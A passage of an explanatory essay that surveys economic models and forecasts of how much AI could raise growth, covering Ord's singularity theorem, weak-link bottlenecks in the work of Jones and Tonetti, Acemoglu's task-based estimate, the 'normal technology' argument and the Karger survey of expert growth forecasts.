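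Under Ord's theorem, a singularity requires that the generation times add up to a finite total, however many generations there are, and that A grow without limit. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. A then reaches infinity within that year, even if each generation adds only 1 to A. If the generations instead take six months, then a half, a third and a quarter of six months, and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each generation adds.

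Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that more efficient algorithms could keep shortening training runs. Companies can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. These methods could shorten generation times a great deal, but Ord expects a limit to how much each can shorten them.

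The theorem rules out the infinities in the other models but not the acceleration. While generation times are falling, whether the loop speeds up or fades still depends on whether λ is larger than β. Davidson and co-authors' simulation reaches a singularity within six years, which cannot happen if chip factories take a minimum time to build, but growth could still pass 30% a year. Burtsev's model already includes a delay, which limits the speed of the loop in a similar way. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small gain can at most quadruple each year, however many chips a company buys.

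Delays matter most for chip research, which has the highest estimated returns, perhaps 5, but takes years to complete each cycle of the feedback loop. Software research has returns near 1 and can complete a cycle in months. The low thresholds for automating hardware research are therefore a poor guide to growth over the next few years.

Ord suggests that progress might first accelerate as AI took over research and the time between AI generations fell. Once that time reached its minimum, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and it would eventually level off. If the minimum were one month and each generation doubled software efficiency, efficiency would rise 4,096-fold a year even if the growth rate rose no further.

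## The case that the slowest tasks would hold growth back

AI could speed up its own development and still leave GDP growing slowly if the slowest tasks limited output. Many economists who hold this view expect AI to become very capable and raise growth, but they think the rise in growth will take decades.

### From Baumol's cost disease to weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did in the eighteenth century, while factories need far fewer hours to make the same goods. Musicians' pay still has to rise with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, can slow growth because people may spend a rising share of their income on things whose production improves slowly.

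Suppose people spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on care, and σ is 0.5. Productivity rises by 5% a year in factories and not at all in care. Output at first grows by 2.5% a year. After 94 years factories are a hundred times as productive, but goods make up only 9% of spending, so output grows by less than 0.5% a year.

American growth has not faded in this way, and one explanation is that machines keep taking over tasks from the slow group. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as a continuation of this process. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that growth stays limited by the sectors that are hard to improve. But their model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both production and research. In 2024, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed how growth could stay steady between these two outcomes. Better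 machines shrink the share of income that goes to automated tasks, while further automation raises it, and the two effects can balance.

The idea of weak links comes partly from the 1993 "O-ring" theory of Michael Kremer, whose model of population and ideas appeared earlier. The theory is named after the rubber seals that leaked in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle's other parts, however good, could not make up for a failed seal.

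### What infinitely good software would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are economists at Stanford. If those tasks now account for a share s of output, total output is multiplied by:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

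When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinite productivity in tasks that make up a share s of the economy multiplies output by 1/(1−s). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely good software would give a one-time rise in output of about 2%. Infinite productivity in half of all tasks would give a one-time doubling of output.

| Share of output from infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
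|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value of σ and assume that work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of that work would then raise output by about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the same figure for replacing all such work in a later essay by Charles Jones, but there the work makes up half of the economy's inputs. A 19% gain with that larger share is consistent with a σ of 0.2.

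These are changes in the level of output, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A doubling would add about seven percentage points to annual growth if it took ten years, but less than two if it took forty.

The formula also understates the gains because it holds the output of the other tasks fixed, although AI would free people to do them. If everyone AI replaced could do the remaining work equally well, the exponent would rise from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). With σ at 0.5 and AI taking over half of all tasks, output would then quadruple instead of doubling, as in the hospital ward where nurses spent the time they saved on bedside care. With σ at 0.2, the gain from replacing half of all inputs would be 138% instead of 19%. Not every programmer could become an electrician, so the true gain would probably lie between the two figures, but the higher one becomes more relevant over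 several decades.

### How much past growth came from automation

To study automation over time, Jones and Tonetti separate three sources of productivity growth: machines getting better at their tasks, people getting better at theirs, and everything else. They use official data on US private business from 1950 to 2023, on farming from 1950 to 2021, and on computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017.

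The data do not show which tasks machines did in each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list around a hundred essential tasks in each sector, all of which people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade, and the researchers averaged the estimates. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, slightly more slowly after 2000 than in the previous 25 years.

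In the model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch does not raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine improves faster than a person would. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no further tasks. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost. Machines would have become much better at the same third of tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that they earned almost no share of income, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. Within most single industries, where the comparison starts only in 1987, the share of growth lost is much smaller, at 50% in retail and software and 20% in computers.

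The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find its margin of error. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the data would support only a minimum yearly advantage of 0.1 points for machines over people, and little of the result would remain. The choice of σ matters less. The loss is at least 57% with σ at 0.1, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134%, which means productivity would have fallen.

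The analysis also assumes that machines first take over tasks at which people are relatively unproductive. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects tend to be easy for people and hard for machines.

### Two simulations of the future

In Jones and Tonetti's model of future growth, output funds research, research improves machines, and machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They set β, which measures how hard new ideas are to find, to 3, close to Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole US economy.

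In the first simulation, machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

Later growth depends on the hardest tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth climbs very slowly towards 19%. If machines eventually take over the last task, growth explodes. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts infinite income about two centuries away in that case. The three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so people living through them could not tell from growth statistics which one they were on.

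The second simulation applies the computer industry's pace to the whole economy. In that industry, machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. This is an extreme case rather than a forecast, since it already puts growth at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual American rate.

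Jones and Tonetti's model produces an explosion once the last weak links have gone, and the second simulation gives an idea of how long weak links delay it. With a starting growth rate of 4.2% and the same strength of feedback as in this simulation, the simple growth equation from the first section reaches infinity after about 23 years, compared with about 40 years when weak links are included.

The results are still changing. In Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a set of slides from May, growth in the fast simulation reaches 13% in 2040 instead of nearly 10%, while the slow simulation is almost unchanged. The newer version uses a σ of 0.2, according to a critical reply, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

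The slow simulation is also close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for whether growth eventually explodes as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. With σ at 0.3, growth explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year. Their estimate of the historical rate is 1.7%, and ChatGPT's dating of automation is nowhere near accurate enough to distinguish the two rates. The model is therefore much better evidence that growth would accelerate slowly at the historical pace of automation than that it would never explode.

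### Charles Jones on the coming decades

In an essay also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones considers it quite possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth. But US growth stayed at about 2% a year through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might only do the same. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can solve a huge set of equations in an instant, but a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving.

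Jones's slides give self-driving cars as an example of how long the last weak links can take to automate. In 2005 driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, a US military research agency, but more than twenty years later most cars still need drivers. Radiologists are another example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, because AI would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more, partly because they do much besides reading scans.

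Both examples show that a capable machine can leave a job or an industry largely unchanged for a decade or more, though AI's effect could still be large in the end. Jones expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also thinks weak links could allow great harm long before the large gains arrive, because someone could use AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system. The economist Arnold Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, quotes Jones's warning that the essay is "inherently speculative" and will probably prove wrong in many respects.

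### Bottlenecks in research

Weak links could also slow research, on which most forecasts of explosive growth depend. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), divides research into tasks, as other models divide production, and argues that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates much of research. A drug company may use AI to propose thousands of molecules in a day, but it still has to make them, test them in animals and wait for patients to respond.

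Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up 60% of the cost of research, and σ is 0.5. Under the production formula, research output then rises 2.5-fold, or 6.25-fold if researchers move all the money they save into the remaining tasks. With the returns to research that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy, technology would eventually be 34% better in the first case and 80% better in the second. If those gains were spread over twenty years, they would add roughly 1.5 to 3 percentage points a year to technology growth, a historic acceleration but far from explosive.

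The result would be larger for software research, because its returns are nearer 1. Software research also has fewer physical steps, although the computing power needed for experiments could be a weak link. Bottlenecks in research are therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of rapid progress in medicine or materials than to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion.

### The evidence that σ is below 1

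If σ were 1 or more, no task would be essential, and infinite productivity in even one task would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti cite three estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. The preferred average in a review of many earlier studies is 0.3, and two more recent papers estimate 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. These figures should be upper limits on σ, because firms can replace labour with capital partly by automating more tasks, whereas σ measures how well one task makes up for another when the division of work stays fixed.

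Computers' share of income provides a separate check on whether σ is above or below 1. When something becomes much cheaper, people use more of it. If σ is above 1, their use grows enough to raise its share of income, and if σ is below 1, the share falls. Computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing became far cheaper and spread almost everywhere.

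The fall since 2000 is good evidence that σ is below 1 for computing, but weak evidence of how far below, because even a σ of 0.9 would make the share fall. The share rose in the 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper, probably because firms were finding new uses for them. The data cannot separate this effect from substitution. The figures also come from a December 2024 release, before much of the recent spending on AI.

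The value of infinite software depends little on how far σ is below 1. But if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, output would rise 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3 and 8,000-fold with σ at 0.75.

Nobody has measured σ for changes of that size. The estimates come from ordinary differences in wages, prices and equipment, and the models assume that the same number holds however abundant some tasks become. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption when AI replaces labour. Training an AI system for a task has a fixed cost, so whether it pays depends on how often people need the task done. A training cost of $1 million comes to $1,000 per part for a factory that inspects a thousand parts, but ten cents per part for one that inspects ten million. The ease of replacing labour with AI should therefore increase as markets grow or training gets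 cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed list of tasks that have always been necessary. A farmer must till the soil, whether by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. But people sometimes find a way to avoid the need for a slow task. A vaccine, for example, removes the need to nurse people with the disease. If very capable AI found many such ways, today's estimates of σ would overstate how much weak links limit growth. Some tasks, such as building power stations, would be much harder to avoid.

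### How fast automation would have to move

Jones and Tonetti's equations show how much faster automation would have to become for explosive growth. As long as capital's share of income is stable, and leaving aside other sources of productivity, output per worker grows at roughly this rate:

growth = (rate at which people improve) + x/(1−σ)

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3 and people improving by 0.5% a year, machines would have to take over about 16% of the remaining tasks every year for the economy to grow 30% a year. That is nearly ten times the pace since 1950. At that rate, the human share of tasks would fall from 19% to about 3% in a decade. With σ at 0.5, machines would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks a year.

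A constant x gives constant growth, so growth keeps accelerating only if x keeps rising. Davidson and colleagues, whose condition for explosive growth appeared in the previous section, show that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. For example, suppose that σ is 0.5, machines are almost infinitely productive at the tasks they do, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Output then quadruples each time the human share of tasks halves. If the first halving takes four years, the second two, the third one and so on, output grows without limit within eight years, even though people still do essential tasks until then.

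The result establishes what is possible, not how fast automation will go. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model is unlikely to persuade people who expect fast growth, because almost nothing in it is specific to AI. Coey was responding to an earlier version, but most of the objections also apply to the later one:

- New ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are largest.
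- There is only one stock of ideas, so AI research cannot accelerate separately from the rest of research.
- The numbers come from decades in which AI could do very little, and AI may itself make ideas easier to find.
- The model has no "digital workers", whose numbers could grow with investment in AI.
- Machines replace people at a task or do nothing for them, whereas AI might make a nurse or an electrician more productive.

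The second objection is probably the most serious. The estimates in the previous section put β at about 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, far below the 3 that Jones and Tonetti use for all ideas. Their fast simulation partly makes up for this by speeding up machines everywhere, but it doesn't include the loop. Digital workers would matter less than Coey suggests. In the model, investment can already buy machines that fully replace people at a task, so digital workers would help with a weak link only if they could do that task.

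*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives some theoretical support to the first objection. In its model, machines improve at a task as they gather data on it, and when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put more capital into the tasks where data are scarce. Machines then improve at the next task to be automated about as fast as at the tasks they already do, and the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's effect. But the rewards for improving the slowest tasks have long been high. Schools, hospitals and builders have had reason to save labour for a century, and have not managed to do so in many of their tasks.

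The blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model and attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will do general physical work as well as people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people could still be doing for decades include calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The forecast assumes that rapid progress on computer-based tasks will extend to physical ones, and it would require robot production to grow much faster than it has so far.

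Bayesian Investor adds that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. That goes too far, because σ would still determine how much a shortage of energy or materials held back everything else.

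## The case for small gains over a decade

Instead of using long-run growth models, some economists ask how much AI could save over about ten years on the work people do now. Their estimates range from under 0.1 to about 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The low estimates assume that businesses will use AI for only a fraction of the work it can do and will take years to start.

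### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reaches the best-known low estimate by multiplying three numbers:

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share worth automating × cost saving

- Tasks that AI could largely do, which economists call exposed, account for about 20% of GDP.
- Businesses will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
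- AI lowers the cost of those tasks by about 14%. In trials, AI tools saved roughly a quarter of workers' time, and labour makes up a little over half of the cost.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a ten-year gain of 0.64%. With unrounded inputs it is 0.66%, the figure Acemoglu gave in Fortune (2024). The often-quoted 0.71% comes from the first draft, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). In that draft, Acemoglu also argues that the true gain is probably below 0.55%, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn, while many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success from which AI could learn.

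### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that a small cost saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%. Economists don't have to work out how the rest of the economy adjusts, because if firms already use workers and money where they are worth most, moving a little of either elsewhere gains almost nothing.

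The adjustment matters when savings are large. Suppose paperwork and bedside care each make up half of a hospital ward's costs, and AI makes paperwork 90% cheaper. If the ward kept the same mix of the two, it would save 45%, as the theorem implies. By changing the mix, it could save 57% if σ is 0.5, 68% if σ is 1 and 82% if σ is 2.

The error hardly matters for changes as small as Acemoglu's. With σ at 0.5, the exact gain from his rounded inputs is 0.67% instead of 0.64%. Anyone who disputes his result therefore has to dispute the inputs or object to what the calculation leaves out.

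### The same calculation with larger inputs

The share of GDP exposed to AI depends on how researchers read one set of ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu took the middle category to mean that AI could do 50% of a task, and left it out. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, points out that the category covers tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of. Counting them at 70%, and giving more weight to the next category, raises the exposed share from 20% to 40% of GDP.

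Arnon, who works on the Penn Wharton Budget Model, also expects the average saving in labour costs to grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. If labour remains 56% of the cost of a task, a 40% labour saving lowers the total cost by 22%.

The estimated share of exposed work worth automating is probably also too low. In August 2026 AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Arnon estimates that about 63% of work in computing and mathematical occupations is exposed to AI, so Anthropic may already have automated around 42% of its exposed work. An AI company is an unusually favourable case, so 42% is a generous estimate for the whole economy, even ten years from now.

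| Assumptions | Exposed share of GDP | Share worth automating | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.64% | 0.06 points |
| Arnon's exposed share | 40% | 23% | 14% | 1.3% | 0.13 points |
| Larger labour savings as well | 40% | 23% | 22% | 2.0% | 0.20 points |
| Every industry automates as much as Anthropic | 40% | 42% | 22% | 3.7% | 0.36 points |
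| Businesses automate all exposed tasks | 40% | 100% | 22% | 8.8% | 0.85 points |
| AI does half of all work with no labour cost | 50% | 100% | 56% | 28% | 2.5 points |

Doubling any one factor doubles the gain, so the most important factor is the one that could change most. The exposed share can't rise far above 40% without robots, since work on computers makes up half of the economy's inputs even by Charles Jones's higher figure. The share worth automating could more than quadruple from 23%. It also has the weakest evidence, because the 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. Companies often have to build a vision system for a single task, whereas they can apply a general-purpose language model to a new task at little extra cost.

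The saving per task could rise almost as much if AI replaced workers instead of assisting them. In the last two rows, the changes are too large for Hulten's theorem to be accurate, so the figures are only rough. But even the last row adds 2.5 points a year. Whatever the inputs, this kind of calculation cannot produce explosive growth, because it counts only savings on existing work. A low result is therefore weak evidence against forecasts that depend on AI speeding up research or multiplying the workforce.

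### The OECD, Penn Wharton and Goldman Sachs

Other forecasters use similar reasoning but different inputs, measures and dates. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, usually rises more than TFP because firms also invest in new equipment. *Miracle or Myth*, an earlier OECD paper, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

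| Forecaster | Gain from AI | Horizon | Measure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 0.2–1.3 points a year | Ten years | Labour productivity in G7 countries | Businesses adopt AI at a slow, medium or fast pace |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% in total by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | Fifty years | US TFP and GDP | AI spreads at a pace like that of earlier digital technologies |
| Goldman Sachs, potential gain | 1.5 points a year, about 15% in total | Ten years of widespread adoption | US labour productivity | AI automates 25% of work tasks |
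| Goldman Sachs, dated forecast | 0.1 points in 2027, rising to 0.4 in 2034 | To 2034 | US GDP growth | Companies take years to adopt AI |

The OECD range appears in *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit at Évian. It is wide because the gains depend on how quickly countries adopt AI and on their mix of industries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) expect 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries that specialise most in exposed industries, and gains up to 50% smaller in several others. By comparison, G7 labour productivity grew by only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to the OECD's 2026 growth report, quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). An extra 1.3 points would roughly triple that rate.

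Penn Wharton projects that the yearly gain will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade as businesses run out of profitable new uses. The US Congressional Budget Office's estimate is also near the low end. Its February 2026 outlook adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth for AI, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

The 1.5 points in Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* apply to a decade in which adoption is widespread. The bank's October 2023 forecast of GDP growth for specific years spreads the gain over a longer period, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023). If the boost in that forecast rises evenly from 2027 to 2034, GDP would be about 2% higher by 2034, which is close to Penn Wharton's 1.5% by 2035. A later forecast, Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy’s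 Potential Growth Rate* (2025), still puts the main acceleration only in the early 2030s.

Goldman Sachs disagrees with Acemoglu about AI's eventual effect on GDP. *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, a 2024 news report, compares the bank's forecast of a 15% rise with his estimate of 1.1%. The bank assumes AI will take over 25% of tasks, more than five times his 4.6%. That difference alone would raise his estimate to about 6%. The rest of the gap comes from other assumptions, including that many workers whose tasks AI takes over will move to new ones.

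### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if its abilities keep advancing quickly. They call AI a "normal technology" but compare it to electricity and expect its effects to be profound eventually.

They divide the process into four stages, each with its own limits on speed: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Passing the bar exam, for example, does not show that an AI system can do a lawyer's daily work, and a product that is usually right may still be too unreliable for a court filing. The last stage can be the slowest because it often requires many people to agree. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not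 replacing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI often speeds up work that was not a bottleneck. In law, competition can also cancel the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, each lawyer looks more productive, but clients get no more justice for their money. Acemoglu's method would count part of that apparent gain as a saving.

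They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day.

Adoption figures look very different depending on whether they measure how many people use AI or how much they use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But Narayanan notes in the slide deck *AI as Normal Technology* that when about 40% of US adults used generative AI, they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI saves a quarter of the labour in those hours, productivity rises by about 0.1%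 to 0.9%.

The headline figure is thus good evidence that people can get and try AI quickly, but not that they have reorganised their work around it. Access still matters because someone who already has AI on a phone can start using it for more tasks, whereas earlier computer users had to buy a machine first. Agents that carry out whole projects could also do far more work than one would estimate from the hours people spend with AI.

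### Electricity, computers and the J-curve

Earlier technologies were slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power did little for British growth until after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. The IMF (2025) adds that steam, electricity and computers all required businesses to reorganise.

Electricity is the usual example. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* summarises the historian Paul David's account, in which factories needed nearly half a century to take full advantage of the dynamo, an electric generator developed in the 1870s. Many factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the work. Computers followed a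 similar course. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

Reorganising can even lower measured productivity at first, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) explains that businesses spend time and money on training and new procedures, which statisticians mostly do not count as output. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year and assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output drops to 90. A year later all 100 are back at their old jobs and the firm makes 120 units. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 33%, although the lasting gain is 20%.

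Under the J-curve, weak productivity figures today are compatible with large gains later, which weakens the evidence for a small effect. OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* notes that economists still struggle to find AI's effect in economy-wide statistics, but they would have much the same difficulty early in a slow but large transformation.

The historical cases are few, though, and they don't establish a minimum time for reorganising. Factories had to buy motors and often put up new buildings, while much office work is already done on computers that can run AI.

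### Improving AI and faster research

The most serious objection to the low estimates is that they treat AI's abilities as nearly fixed and leave out its effect on research. Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings around the time GPT-4 was released in 2023, and most of the trials behind the cost savings tested assistants from 2022 to 2024. By METR's measure, the length of tasks AI can complete has grown roughly sevenfold a year since 2023. A ten-year forecast based on those early models probably understates what businesses will be able to automate, even if they adopt AI slowly.

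Leaving out AI's effect on research could matter more. At the returns to research that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy, doubling research effort would eventually raise the level of technology by about 25%, nearly forty times the gain Acemoglu estimates over ten years. Arnon acknowledges that Penn Wharton's projection omits new products, changes in quality and effects on innovation.

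Acemoglu's answer depends on the ten-year horizon. He left out scientific breakthroughs because he thought them unlikely to have large economic effects that soon. AI's recent results in mathematics and physics make such breakthroughs look much less remote than they did in 2024. His view that the economic effects would take longer holds up better, because new drugs still need years of trials and new materials need factories. He also warns that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing ways to manipulate people online, could raise GDP while making people worse off.

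Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not remove the obstacles that matter. An AI system cannot change a hospital's liability rules or gather years of experience in real workplaces by redesigning its own software. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and produce systems so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do will no longer apply.

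The reply from Narayanan and Kapoor is strongest for hospitals, courts and other regulated institutions. It is weaker for new companies built around AI, and weakest for AI research itself, where the developers of a system are also its first users and need nobody else to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

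## Whether the disagreement is about AI's abilities or about the economy

Two people can forecast different growth because they disagree about what AI will be able to do, or because they disagree about how the same AI would affect the economy. Better tests of AI systems could settle the first disagreement, but the second may last until businesses have used the systems for years.

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth, such as 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. He concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters differ mainly over AI's abilities, and much less over how fast businesses will adopt AI or how well its work can replace people's.

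Some evidence fits the view that the disagreement is about AI's abilities. Forecasts of double-digit growth are common among people who work in AI, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year. Economists also make very different assumptions about what AI can do. Acemoglu counts savings on a small share of today's tasks, while the growth theorists Trammell and Korinek ask what happens if machines can do everything.

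But published forecasts can't fully separate the two explanations, because each forecaster chose their own question, dates and assumptions. Amodei may be more optimistic than Acemoglu about both AI's abilities and the speed of adoption. A cleaner test is to describe the same AI to many people and ask each how much growth it would bring.

### The Karger survey

Karger and colleagues ran such a test between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the paper. Open Philanthropy, which also published Davidson's reports on explosive growth, funded the research.

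Respondents gave probabilities to three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

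AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions covered what AI could do, but respondents had to judge for themselves how much people would use it.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%. These estimates are probably out of date. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but GPT-6 Astra has already solved nearly all of 50 unpublished physics problems.

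The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly US growth, with AI company staff and policy researchers combined as AI experts.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
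| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are near 2%. Growth of 3.5% would also be high by recent standards, since the United States last exceeded it over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. But no group's median was close to 30%, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks.

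In their written reasons, economists most often said that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers had. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought rapid progress could itself hold back growth if many people left work or society became unstable. Karger and colleagues found that the most optimistic fifth of respondents tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

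### How a decomposition separates the disagreements

Suppose forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Overall, A forecasts 4.4% and B forecasts 2.8%.

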